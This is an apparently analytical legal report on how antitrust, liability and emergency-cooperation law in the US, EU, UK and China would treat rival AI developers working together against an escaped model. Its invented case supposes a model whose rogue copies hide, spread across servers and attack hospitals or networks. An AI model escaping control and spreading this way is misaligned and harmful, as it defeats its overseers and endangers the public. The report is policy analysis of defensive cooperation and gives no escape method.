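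An older statute gives more protection to information about critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecommunications, that a company voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security. If the company made the submission in good faith, nobody may use the submission itself in a civil case without the company's written consent. Plaintiffs can still get the underlying facts from the company's own files, and the statute would not protect A's message to B. Federal evidence rules prevent plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence. A can therefore fix the flaw without making its position worse, but the jury may still see the report explaining why the flaw needed fixing.

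Deleting the rogue copies creates the opposite risk, because they are evidence of what A's model did, and A must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. The team should save an image of each server, with the owner's permission, before removing anything. The FBI copied the web shells in 2021 before deleting them.

### Liability shields from other emergencies

The antitrust protections in the cooperative research statute and the 2015 Act would not reduce the hospital's award, and neither would a new exemption that covered only antitrust law. B's lawyer could therefore be certain that the joint effort was legal under the Sherman Act and still advise B not to join.

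Congress has limited liability for damage in other fields. It passed the SAFETY Act of 2002 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which left companies afraid that selling security products could ruin them if an attack succeeded. The Department of Homeland Security can approve a technology in advance and cap the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires. The seller also pays no punitive damages, and pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its fault.

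B could apply for approval of its tracing model now, since a decision takes months. But the cap applies only to claims arising from an act that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as terrorism. The definition requires an unlawful act using methods "designed or intended" to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. A terrorist group's release of A's model would meet it, but an accidental escape probably would not. Even with a human attacker, it is uncertain whether the cap would apply. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, the hotel company MGM argued that the Act protected it because its security contractor had an approved service, but it settled with the victims before a court ruled.

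Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the President authorise the Defense Department and certain other agencies to give contractors exceptional terms when this would help national defence. Agencies have used it to promise to pay uninsured claims arising from unusually hazardous work, while leaving victims free to sue. In 1998 the Army gave such an indemnity to the maker of its anthrax vaccine.

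This indemnity is the existing protection that best fits joint defence, because it applies whatever the source of the danger. If the Pentagon hired A, B and C to remove rogue copies that threatened military networks, it could indemnify all three. It would need a contract with each company and the approval of a senior official, so a team that formed on its own initiative and told officials afterwards would not be covered. The companies could also lose the indemnity if their top managers acted in bad faith. Developers could agree on the contract wording with the government before an emergency.

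The broadest protection comes from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, which covers vaccines, drugs, medical devices and similar countermeasures against a public health threat. Once the health secretary issues a declaration, people who make, distribute or administer the listed products are immune from almost all claims for harm caused by those products, except for death or serious injury due to wilful misconduct. If A's model helped somebody to release a pathogen, the Act could protect the companies that made the vaccine, but not the engineers who deleted the model, because their software is not a medical countermeasure.

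Congress could copy the idea for rogue systems, but victims might go uncompensated. The 2005 Act set up a fund to compensate injured people in place of lawsuits, and by 2025 it had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims over Covid products. Companies got their protection much faster. The health secretary's Covid declaration, published in March 2020, backdated their immunity to 4 February.

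## How would competition law in the EU, the UK and China treat joint defence?

European, British and Chinese competition law would probably let A and its rivals exchange technical warnings and study the escaped model together. An agreement to suspend products would be risky under all three, as it is in the United States. But companies in the EU, the UK and China can defend even a serious restriction by proving that its benefits outweigh the harm, which the American per se rule does not allow.

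### The European prohibition

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". The European Commission enforces the article alongside national authorities and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Customers can sue in national courts, but normally recover only their actual loss and interest.

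Article 101 also covers concerted practices, in which competitors make no agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), officials presume that a company that receives a rival's commercially sensitive plans will act on them, unless it publicly distances itself or reports the contact. A public announcement can also form part of a concerted practice if it signals to rivals how a company intends to behave. The chief executives who endorsed slower AI development in September 2026 therefore could not defend themselves in Europe simply by showing that they did so publicly.

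European lawyers call an agreement a restriction by object when it harms competition so plainly that an authority need not show any effect on the market. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023) gives price-fixing, limits on production capacity and the sharing out of customers as the main examples. The Court added that an agreement can be a restriction by object even if it has a legitimate aim.

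In 2008, the EU Court of Justice held that an agreement among Irish beef processors restricted competition by object, although they meant it as a remedy for a crisis in their industry. Their slaughterhouses had far more capacity than they needed, so they had agreed to cut it by a quarter, and the companies that stayed in business would compensate those that left.

A, B and C would have a better case. A two-week suspension to repair a flaw is not a permanent cut, and the Court interprets "restriction by object" narrowly. The guidelines base that classification on reliable experience that a type of agreement does harm, or on features that make it particularly harmful, and Europe has no experience of emergency suspensions of AI models. But the Commission can classify a type of agreement as a restriction by object for the first time.

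### The four conditions for an exemption

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that restricts competition, whether by object or by effect, if the companies prove that it meets four conditions.

1. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, by enough to make up for the harm to competition. Keeping rogue copies out of cloud services might qualify.

2. Users must receive a fair share of the benefit. The guidelines count the companies' customers and later purchasers as users.

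3. Every restriction must be indispensable. If B and C could have checked their models without taking them offline, the suspension fails.

4. The companies must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. This is a problem for three developers with 95% of business spending on model access. They would be safer suspending only the models that share the flaw.

The second condition is the hardest to reconcile with public safety. Suppose the suspension costs each European subscriber $10 worth of service. If the flaw would have let the rogue system into one account in 200, at an average cost of $3,000 per breached account, the suspension saves each subscriber $15 on average and meets the condition. At one account in 500, it saves only $6 and fails, no matter how many hospitals it protects.

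The guidelines' chapter on sustainability agreements offers a partial way round this. Companies may count benefits to society at large if the customers harmed by the agreement largely overlap with the people who benefit. Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines* notes that "sustainability" includes economic and social development as well as the environment. Developers with millions of European customers could argue that safe hospitals and networks count as sustainability benefits, but the argument is untested.

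### Rules made in the public interest

The Court has held that a few rules fall outside Article 101 because they serve the public. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch Bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that this could restrict competition, but held that the Bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary to keep lawyers independent and their clients' affairs confidential. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers lost their challenge to the anti-doping rules under which they had been suspended. A rule falls outside Article 101 on this basis if it pursues a legitimate public aim, is genuinely necessary for that aim, and restricts competition no more than the aim requires.

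The Superleague judgment narrowed the *Wouters* exception. FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, ran their own competitions, required clubs to get their approval before joining a new one, and threatened to sanction clubs that joined without it. The Court agreed that football may need approval rules, but found that these rules lacked transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria and therefore restricted competition by object. It then held that the exception never applies to such restrictions, which can be exempted only under the stricter Article 101(3).

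Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* criticises this limit as unnecessary and asks whether it has made the exception practically obsolete. Its author had represented complainants in a related case against the International Skating Union. The Court also tied the exception particularly to bodies that regulate a profession or a sport, and AI developers have no such body. An industry association might still use the exception for a rule that members must report an escaped model within an hour, but not for a rule that a court classed as an output restriction.

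The football case also matters to any group that decides when F, the small developer in the invented case, may return to the market. If F's competitors make that decision, they need to publish the criteria before they apply them and keep any sanction proportionate.

### Joint research and warnings

European law is more permissive about the technical part of A's plan. Under the guidelines, non-confidential technical matters relevant to a whole industry, including health and safety, are generally not commercially sensitive. A can therefore describe the flaw to B, but A's plans to withdraw a model are as sensitive in Europe as in the United States.

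If companies could not carry out a project alone, their cooperation generally does not restrict competition, provided that they could not have managed with milder restrictions. A fits this description, because it cannot search D's and E's servers. But European law is strict about side promises. A restriction counts as ancillary only if the cooperation would be impossible without it, not merely harder or less profitable. B's promise not to exploit A's logs might qualify, but a promise not to recruit each other's engineers would be more doubtful.

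*Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) automatically exempts many joint research agreements. If the companies already compete in products that the research would improve or replace, their combined market share must not exceed 25%. No market-share limit applies if the research would create an entirely new demand, as a vaccine against a previously untreatable virus would.

The result therefore depends on what the team is building. A tool that finds escaped models across several clouds might satisfy a new demand, in which case the developers' 95% share would not matter. If officials regarded it as improved intrusion-detection software, they would look at the companies' share of that market, which may be small. A joint repair of the flaw in the developers' own language models would improve existing products, and the three companies' combined share would be far over the limit. Companies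 have to assess each agreement above the limit on its own facts, but the regulation does not presume that it is illegal.

All members must have access to the final results, including C, which contributed only chips. The agreement also must not limit what members produce or sell, with narrow exceptions for jointly exploiting the results. A single clause suspending the coding assistants would remove the exemption from the whole agreement, so A's lawyers should keep such a clause out of the research contract.

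### Hospital medicines and diesel exhausts

The Commission has shown that it can approve emergency cooperation quickly. In April 2020, European hospitals were running short of sedatives, muscle relaxants and other drugs needed for Covid patients on ventilators. Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, formally asked the Commission on 6 April whether its members could work together, and the Commission replied with a comfort letter on 8 April. Morgan Lewis' *The Return of the Comfort Letter* describes it as the first in almost 20 years.

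The European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020) allowed manufacturers to forecast demand jointly, pool information on stocks and capacity, supply each other with ingredients, and decide together which factory should switch to which drug. In normal times, deciding this together would look like dividing up production. The Commission required the manufacturers to open the cooperation to any other manufacturer, keep minutes, send it copies of their agreements, and share sensitive data only where indispensable. Companies would see each other's figures only in aggregated form. The letter excluded any discussion of prices, and the cooperation had to end once the risk of shortages was over.

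A's pool could accept most of these terms, but two features of the 2020 case would be missing. The drug makers wanted to produce more, whereas a suspension would reduce supply. The Commission had also asked the industry to cooperate on 2 April and had discussed the plan with the association before the formal request, so the whole process took longer than two days.

The fine on German car makers a year later concerned technical cooperation that restricted competition. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group were developing systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged estimates of AdBlue consumption. The Commission found that this removed the companies' uncertainty about whether a rival would clean its exhaust better than the law required.

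The European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million for colluding on technical development. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). The Commission cut all the fines by 20% because it had never before treated this kind of collusion as a cartel. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021), the BMW Group said the talks had not influenced its products and complained that the Commission had entered "uncharted territory".

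The car makers agreed to hold back a technology that would have protected the public, so the case is not a direct precedent against a safety pause. But a pact to limit how quickly AI models improve would also limit technical development. Companies in a doubtful pact have another reason for caution, because the first to report it can escape the fine, as Daimler did.

The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the manufacturers, is more useful to AI developers because it lists joint work that officials saw no reason to act against. The companies had built a common software platform for dosing AdBlue, but each adapted it to its own cars. They had also set minimum quality requirements that each could exceed, and standardised the filler neck so that any bottle would fit. By analogy, A, B and C could build one detector and set minimum security rules, as long as each remained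 free to do better. They should not agree to cap the protection that any of them offers.

### Britain

The UK's Competition Act 1998 prohibits anticompetitive agreements and exempts those that meet four conditions, with both rules modelled on EU law. A manager who agrees with competitors to limit supply in the UK can also face up to five years in prison, but commits no offence if the companies publish the arrangement in an official gazette before carrying it out.

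The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on environmental agreements in October 2023. When an agreement fights climate change, companies can count its benefits to everyone in the UK, whether or not they buy the product. A needs this kind of balancing of public benefit, but the guidance concerns the environment, and for other environmental aims the CMA still looks mainly at the customers affected.

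Under the guidance's "open-door" policy, companies can also ask the CMA for informal advice on a planned environmental agreement. The CMA has promised not to fine companies that discussed their plan with it and addressed any concerns it raised. The Fairtrade Foundation used this policy in 2023 for a plan in which supermarkets would jointly commit to buying Fairtrade goods. AI developers could ask for similar treatment, though the published policy does not entitle them to it. A promise not to fine would not stop customers from suing.

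Ministers have a stronger power under the 1998 Act, which lets them exclude agreements from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy" and backdate the exclusion. In late March 2020 they used it to let supermarkets coordinate deliveries, staffing and opening hours, with effect from 1 March. If B and C helped A on a Saturday, a British minister could make their agreement lawful the following week, but they would have no guarantee of this when they acted.

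### China

China's Anti-Monopoly Law bans agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output, divide markets or boycott others. It also expressly bans agreements to restrict the development of new technology or products, so a pact to slow AI development would fit its wording more closely than the Sherman Act's.

Article 20 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended in 2022, exempts agreements made for listed purposes, including research into new products, common standards, and public interests such as saving energy, protecting the environment and disaster relief. The companies must also prove that the agreement will not seriously restrict competition and that consumers will share in its benefits. A joint response to an attack on hospitals would fit naturally under disaster relief, and joint work on a detector could count as research. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which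 enforces the law, promised in April 2020 to apply the exemption to cooperation against Covid, including work on medicines and vaccines.

It is hard to predict how China's competition law would apply to a foreign-led pool, because the regulator has published few exemption decisions. The law covers conduct abroad that restricts competition inside China. If A, B and C have no Chinese customers, suspending their products would have little effect there. The legal risk rises if G, the Chinese developer in the invented case, joins the suspension, or if the others agree to refuse G access to the detector.

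### Several authorities at once

American permission does not protect companies from these authorities. In the 1980s, American wood-pulp exporters argued before the Court of Justice that the Commission should not punish them for belonging to an export association that an American statute exempted from antitrust law. The Court rejected the argument in 1988 because the statute allowed export cartels but did not require them, so the companies could have obeyed both systems by not forming one. An American safe harbour that allowed developers to act together, but did not require it, would leave them in the same position.

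The Court also held that European law applies to an agreement made elsewhere if the companies carry it out in Europe. A pool based entirely in California would therefore come under Article 101 if it withdrew products from French subscribers. A Paris or London laboratory owned by B is part of B, not a separate competitor, but having it there makes it easier for local officials to demand documents and question staff. An independent Paris developer that joined the pool would be a separate party to the agreement.

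Competition law in the EU, the UK and China does not require a permit in advance, so the companies could start work and justify it afterwards. Cautious lawyers would still want a view from each authority. Felstead reports that AI companies fear scrutiny from "domestic and global regulators", and a letter from the US Justice Department would ease only part of that fear. When the European Commission ended its pandemic framework in October 2022, it made guidance letters available for new or unresolved questions. Such a letter does not bind national courts, the CMA or the Chinese regulator.

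None of the three authorities appears to have published guidance on cooperation over AI safety. Law360 reported that the EU antitrust chief thinks competition in AI reduces risk, so the chief may be reluctant to support a pause.

European authorities can act together when they agree on the danger. The Commission and the national authorities jointly announced on 23 March 2020 that they would not actively intervene against necessary, temporary measures to avoid shortages. Without a similar announcement, A's lawyers could divide the plan into separate agreements, so that the London and Paris laboratories could start on the detector at once while each company decided for itself whether to suspend its products.

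## How have other industries been allowed to cooperate in an emergency?

American competitors have obtained formal permission to act together in several emergencies, for instance to make penicillin, move military cargo or distribute masks. The fastest approvals took days, but they came only from the Justice Department and did not stop anyone else from suing. Stronger protection took months and required a federal official at every meeting. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which is in force now, could cover even a joint suspension of AI models, but only the government can start the process.

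### Why the approval must be formal

The oil companies that lost *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* in the Supreme Court in 1940 had started with something close to official permission. In 1933 Congress let industries write codes of conduct and exempted anything covered by an approved code from antitrust law. Petrol prices had collapsed, partly because small refiners could not store their surplus and sold it for whatever they could get. The large companies in the Midwest agreed that each would buy the monthly surplus of one or more small refiners, known as its "dancing partners". Federal officials knew about the scheme and wanted higher prices.

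But the buying scheme itself needed the President's approval under the 1933 law, and he never gave it. In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the part of the law that authorised the codes, but the companies went on buying into 1936. The Court later upheld the convictions of 12 companies and five individuals. Justice William Douglas reasoned that Congress had specified how to obtain immunity, so tacit approval from officials did not provide it.

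Companies that rely on a temporary law, such as the 2015 Act on cyber threat information, need to decide in advance what they will stop doing when it expires.

### Wartime certificates

In the Second World War, the US government relied at first on informal promises. In April 1941 the Attorney General, Robert Jackson, offered not to prosecute companies for joint action that defence agencies had requested and his department had cleared. The promise did not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

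In June 1942, Congress created a way to exempt wartime cooperation between companies from antitrust law. Under section 12 of the Small Business Mobilization Act, the chairman of the War Production Board could certify in writing, after consulting the Attorney General, that an action was necessary to the war. Nobody could then bring a criminal or civil antitrust case over that action. The companies did not have to convince a judge that their plan was reasonable, and the chairman could withdraw the certificate at any time.

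Penicillin makers were among those who exchanged technical information under this protection. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. Better fermentation methods and government money explain much of that increase, so the immunity's contribution is unknown.

The railways illustrate a drawback of such a broad power. A 1943 certificate covered the bureaus through which competing railways had jointly set freight rates since long before the war. In 1948 Congress gave the bureaus a lasting exemption, over President Truman's veto. Section 12 ended after the war, and no official today can suspend antitrust law so simply.

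### How a section 708 agreement works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Section 708 originally let the President immunise any act he had requested under a voluntary agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). In 1975 Congress replaced this blanket immunity with a defence that a company must raise in court.

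The U.S. Code sets out the steps.

1. The President finds that conditions may directly threaten the national defence or preparations for it.

2. The senior official in charge consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's approval to do so.

3. The sponsoring agency must have published rules on how it makes such agreements, at least 30 days before they take effect.

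4. Companies and officials draft the agreement at meetings that the sponsor chairs. The sponsor announces each meeting seven days ahead and keeps a verbatim transcript. The public may attend unless the subject is confidential, for example because it involves classified information.

5. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must then find in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.

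An agreement lasts five years and can be renewed. It is usually a framework that the companies carry out through more detailed "plans of action", each of which needs its own certificate and finding. The members must be reasonably representative of their industry, so A, B and C probably could not be the only members. A federal employee attends every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The sponsor or the Attorney General can end it at any time, and anything the companies do afterwards is not protected.

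In return, a company gets a defence to criminal and civil suits under federal and state antitrust law. It must prove that it followed the rules, that the act fell within the approved plan and that an official actively supervised the agreement. It loses the defence if the other side shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. If B's engineers improvised, B would have to persuade a court that the plan covered what they did.

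Unlike the cooperative research statute and the 2015 Act, section 708 does not exclude agreements to limit output or refuse customers. If the Attorney General found that no milder measure would work, a plan could let A, B and C suspend their coding assistants for two weeks, or let D and E cut off F. No other existing American tool could give companies that much protection from private plaintiffs.

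The section also gives a defence to a company that breaks a contract mainly because of something it did in an emergency to carry out an approved agreement, although the company must still limit the other party's losses. D could use this defence if F sued over its lost servers.

The section 708 defence would not protect the companies from a hospital's negligence claim or from prosecution for entering someone else's server without permission. The Congressional Research Service also doubts that it covers claims under state consumer protection laws, because the section's definition of antitrust law leaves out "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim under California's law against unfair business practices, like the nonprofits' suit of November 2026, might therefore survive the defence.

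In 2009 Congress added a faster procedure for an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". If the President personally decides that an agreement is necessary because of such an event, the sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation and publish its rules and meeting notices as soon as practicable. The Attorney General must still approve the contact with companies and make the written finding. A rogue system that had shut down hospitals or power stations would very probably qualify. A system whose copies were only hiding and spreading might not, although the companies would have the best chance of stopping it at that stage.

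### Tankers, cargo ships and masks

The shipping industry has the longest experience with these agreements. In 1951 tanker owners joined a plan to supply the military with ships in proportion to their fleets, and the Maritime Administration, a federal agency, has sponsored later versions. It also sponsors the 1997 Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, under which shipping lines promise capacity in three stages in exchange for priority on the military's peacetime cargo. Competing lines can meet with military planners to work out whose ships would carry what. By most accounts the military has never activated the stages, because it could charter enough ships commercially, even for the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

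The sealift agreement is useful because the parties agreed on it in peacetime. Its members know whom to call and what they have promised, and they have a commercial reason to stay in it. AI developers with government contracts might respond to a similar incentive.

The pandemic agreement had no such preparation. On 27 March 2020 President Trump authorised two departments to use section 708 against Covid. Responsibility passed to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which published a draft agreement on 19 May. FEMA's *Meeting To Develop Pandemic Response; Voluntary Agreement* (2020) announced a public meeting for 21 May to develop the draft. The agreement took effect on 17 August, 143 days after the President's order.

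Even then the companies could do little but talk, because the first plan of action was not ready. FEMA held a meeting in October to discuss the plan, which covered protective equipment (FEMA, 2020), and published it in December. It announced four more plans the following May (FEMA, 2021), after the worst mask shortages had passed.

According to FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics* (2021), members could share information about supply problems, factory capacity and "pricing considerations", which is more than antitrust law normally allows. A company could leave on 15 days' notice, but lost its legal protection for anything it did afterwards. The agreement was due to expire in August 2025 unless the Attorney General approved a renewal.

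The Energy Department has since used section 708 for nuclear fuel. An executive order in May 2025 directed it to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies, and it issued its rules on 25 August. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025) requires members to keep all related communications with others in the industry for five years. It also lets a single company meet the Secretary of Energy to exchange information without the usual notices, as long as the Attorney General and the FTC promptly receive a copy. A similar rule for AI would let A brief the government within the hour.

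### The oil companies and the International Energy Agency

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the main oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency. They agreed to share oil if supplies fell by at least 7%. The governments did not own the tankers or know where the cargoes were, so the plan depended on competing oil companies telling each other about their shipments and diverting them.

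The American companies would not take part without protection, which Congress provided in December 1975. The U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements* allows antitrust immunity for this work only through a special procedure. As with section 708, the companies needed an approved agreement, and officials monitored their meetings. The agreement was in place by the spring of 1976.

Between 1976 and the late 1980s, the companies and governments ran a series of simulated shortages in which company staff practised reallocating cargoes on paper. The agency has never activated the sharing system for a real shortage. When war began in the Persian Gulf in January 1991, its members released oil from their stocks instead. The American immunity did not clearly cover that kind of response, and Congress widened the wording in 1998.

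A joint defence plan for AI could have the same problem. If the government approved a plan for tracing stolen accounts and the next rogue system spread some other way, the companies would have little protection for what they needed to do. Rehearsals would help expose such gaps. The oil companies could hold theirs because they had legal cover before any shortage.

### Sharing faults without officials in the room

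The Year 2000 problem had a known deadline, because many computers stored years as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies were reluctant to tell each other which products would fail, partly because customers could use such admissions in court. On 14 July 1998 President Clinton called for a law to protect these exchanges, and he signed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act 97 days later.

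The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act exempted cooperation from antitrust law if its sole purpose was to correct or avoid a Year 2000 failure. It did not exempt price-fixing, boycotts or agreements to divide markets or limit output. Companies could use the exemption without applying for it or being officially supervised, and it ended in July 2001. The Act also limited the use of a company's statements about its Year 2000 readiness as evidence against it. An AI developer has no such protection when it tells a rival how its model escaped.

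Few serious failures followed, but countries that had prepared much less also had few, so the outcome is weak evidence that the Act helped. The Act does show that Congress can write a narrow exemption in about three months when it agrees on the danger, though in this case Congress also had a year and a half's warning and engineers already understood the fault.

The nuclear industry set up a permanent body after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. A similar fault had occurred at another plant 18 months earlier, but the operators at Three Mile Island had never heard about the lessons. By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operators, which inspects members' plants, grades them in confidence and circulates reports of accidents and near misses.

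The institute has influence over its members. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then criticised the owner's management so severely that senior executives left. A poor grade from the institute can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The institute's members feared that one more accident would shut all of them down, and AI developers may come to feel the same way.

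The institute has worked without a special antitrust exemption, but that is a weaker precedent than it appears, because American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and hardly competed, while frontier developers compete for the same customers. The institute also had a strong regulator behind it. AI developers could copy its confidential inspections and incident reports under existing law, but they would have to be more careful about grades that might turn customers away from a rival.

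The nuclear industry also shares equipment. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the American regulator required plants to prepare for the loss of all power. The operators jointly stocked two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, with pumps and generators that can reach any American plant within 24 hours. AI developers could reserve chips and detection tools for emergencies in the same way while continuing to run their businesses separately.

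### When joint safety work became an antitrust case

In 1953 American car makers began to cooperate through their trade association on reducing exhaust pollution, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on control devices without royalties. The industry presented this as a public service, since every company would get the best technology.

The Justice Department sued the association and the four largest manufacturers in January 1969, alleging that they had used the programme to prevent any company from gaining an advantage by cleaning up first. According to the complaint, they had agreed to install the devices only on a common date. The department said that one simple device, which burned fumes from the crankcase, could have gone into new cars across the country for 1962, but the companies agreed to wait until 1963. They also told Californian officials that exhaust controls would not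 be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by outside companies in 1964, the car makers fitted their own a year earlier than they had said they could.

The manufacturers settled in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the charges were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging certain confidential technical information. When farmers sued over crops damaged by smog, an appeal court held in 1973 that they could not claim treble damages because antitrust law does not compensate that kind of loss.

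The case shows how a joint programme among A, B and C could create both legal and safety risks. It could start as honest research and turn into a promise that none of them will release a better safeguard first. Most of the people harmed would not be customers, and a court might refuse them damages. The remedy, as in the European diesel case, is to leave each company free to deploy a better safeguard as soon as it is ready.

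### Fast answers in 2020

Congress created an antitrust exemption for medicines in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006. The health secretary can bring together companies that develop vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, and the companies can ask the Attorney General to exempt a written agreement between them. The Attorney General has 15 working days to decide, with a short extension if needed. The exemption is temporary and covers only what the agreement describes. The scheme itself also has an expiry date, which Congress has repeatedly moved. There is little public sign that companies have used the exemption, and it could not cover software that hunts for rogue models.

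Companies made more use of business review letters. The Justice Department issues them only for proposed conduct, so a team cannot get one for work it has already done. The department normally publishes the request and its answer. In 2014 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers asked about changes to its patent policy and waited four months for an answer. Other requests have taken longer.

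On 24 March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer Covid requests within seven calendar days of receiving the information they needed. Eleven days later, on 4 April, the department cleared five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to work with FEMA and each other on finding and delivering protective equipment. FEMA's own section 708 plan for protective equipment followed eight months after that.

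Under the letter, the distributors had to act in support of the government's effort and could not use the cooperation to raise prices or reduce supplies. A similar letter for the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen followed on 20 April.

In July the department answered a request from six companies developing antibody treatments, among them Eli Lilly, Amgen and AstraZeneca. The companies wanted to compare factory capacity and raw materials before anyone knew whose antibody would work, so that they could quickly make more of whichever treatment succeeded. The department accepted this because the companies would not discuss prices and each would make its own production decisions. In September Lilly and Amgen announced that Amgen would help manufacture Lilly's antibodies.

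In May the department had considered something closer to a joint halt. Outbreaks had closed slaughterhouses, leaving pig farmers with animals they could neither sell nor keep. The department said it would not challenge farmers who worked with agriculture officials to kill the animals humanely. This removed pigs from the market, but the farmers were not holding back a product they could sell, as A, B and C would be if they suspended models that still worked.

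### What AI developers could use now

| Tool | Speed | Scope | Supervision | Open to AI developers now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime certificate | As fast as the officials could agree | Any act certified as necessary to the war | Chairman could withdraw it | No, expired |
| Section 708 agreement | 143 days in 2020, and over eight months to the first plan | Any act in an approved plan, including limits on output | Federal employee at every meeting | Yes, if the government starts one |
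| Oil-sharing agreement | Several months in 1975–76 | Sharing oil and shipping data | Officials monitored meetings | No, oil only |
| Year 2000 Act | 97 days to enact, then immediate | Fixing one kind of fault | None | No, expired in 2001 |
| Nuclear operators' institute | About nine months to found | Inspections and incident reports, with no exemption | Federal safety regulator | Yes, by founding a similar body |
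| Countermeasures exemption | 15 working days for a decision | Written agreements on medical products | Health officials and the Attorney General | No, unless the product is medical |
| Business review letter | Usually months, about a week in 2020 | Whatever the request describes, but binds only the Justice Department | Conditions in the letter | Yes |

The business review letter is the easiest of these tools to adapt. The Justice Department could promise to answer requests about rogue systems within seven days, as it did for Covid, and would need no new law to do so. A letter would work well for exchanging warnings and setting up a joint tracing team. It would give much weaker protection to a joint suspension, because subscribers could still sue. Even seven days is too long once an attack has begun, so developers should submit their plan now.

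Section 708 could also protect a suspension, and it has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Most of the rest of the Act does, and a stopgap spending bill moved that date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill became law in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Congress had passed no further extension by 30 November, though a senator involved in the spending bills expected one that would run into February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

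If the Act's other provisions lapsed on 11 December, section 708 would survive, but the Act's definition of "national defense" would not. That definition extends the term to national emergencies, so without it a plaintiff could argue that a rogue system attacking banks is not a defence matter. The last lapse, in October and November 2025, was short.

A lapse would do more damage to the government's power to give orders. Title I of the Act lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. The government could use Title I to buy time on C's chips if officials could show that the law's conditions on scarcity were met. Section 707, which is permanent, protects a company from damages for anything that results from complying with an order under the Act, so C's delayed customers could not win damages from C.

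Section 707 does not require the government to reimburse anyone. Chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange under such orders settled with sick veterans and then asked the government to cover the cost, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim in 1996. A bill before the House would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but as of 13 August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

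The first step towards a section 708 agreement is quick. On 11 June 2026 President Trump made a finding about limited production capacity and supply chains in the defence industry, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes him using the same words as section 708. A finding about rogue AI systems would need a similar memorandum. FEMA would not have to spend 30 days publishing new rules, because it already has general ones in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950*.

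Drafting the agreement and persuading the Attorney General would take much longer, as the pandemic showed. If the government began only after A's model escaped, the consultation alone would take ten days, unless the President invoked the shortcut for critical infrastructure. If it began now, it could get the agreement approved in advance, along with separate plans for tracing copies, lending chips, suspending models and cutting off a dangerous customer. On the Saturday the model escaped, a federal official would then only have to join the call and supervise an approved plan.

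## What would the proposed AI safe harbours allow?

A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would exempt most of A's plan from American antitrust law. Rival developers could warn each other, lend chips and staff, and suspend models together if they notified the Justice Department first. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover cloud providers that jointly refuse a customer, and the bill would not change the law on unauthorised access, negligence or export licences. As of 5 December 2026, Congress has not passed the bill, and the antitrust agencies have issued no guidance on AI safety that could take its place.

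### Six risks

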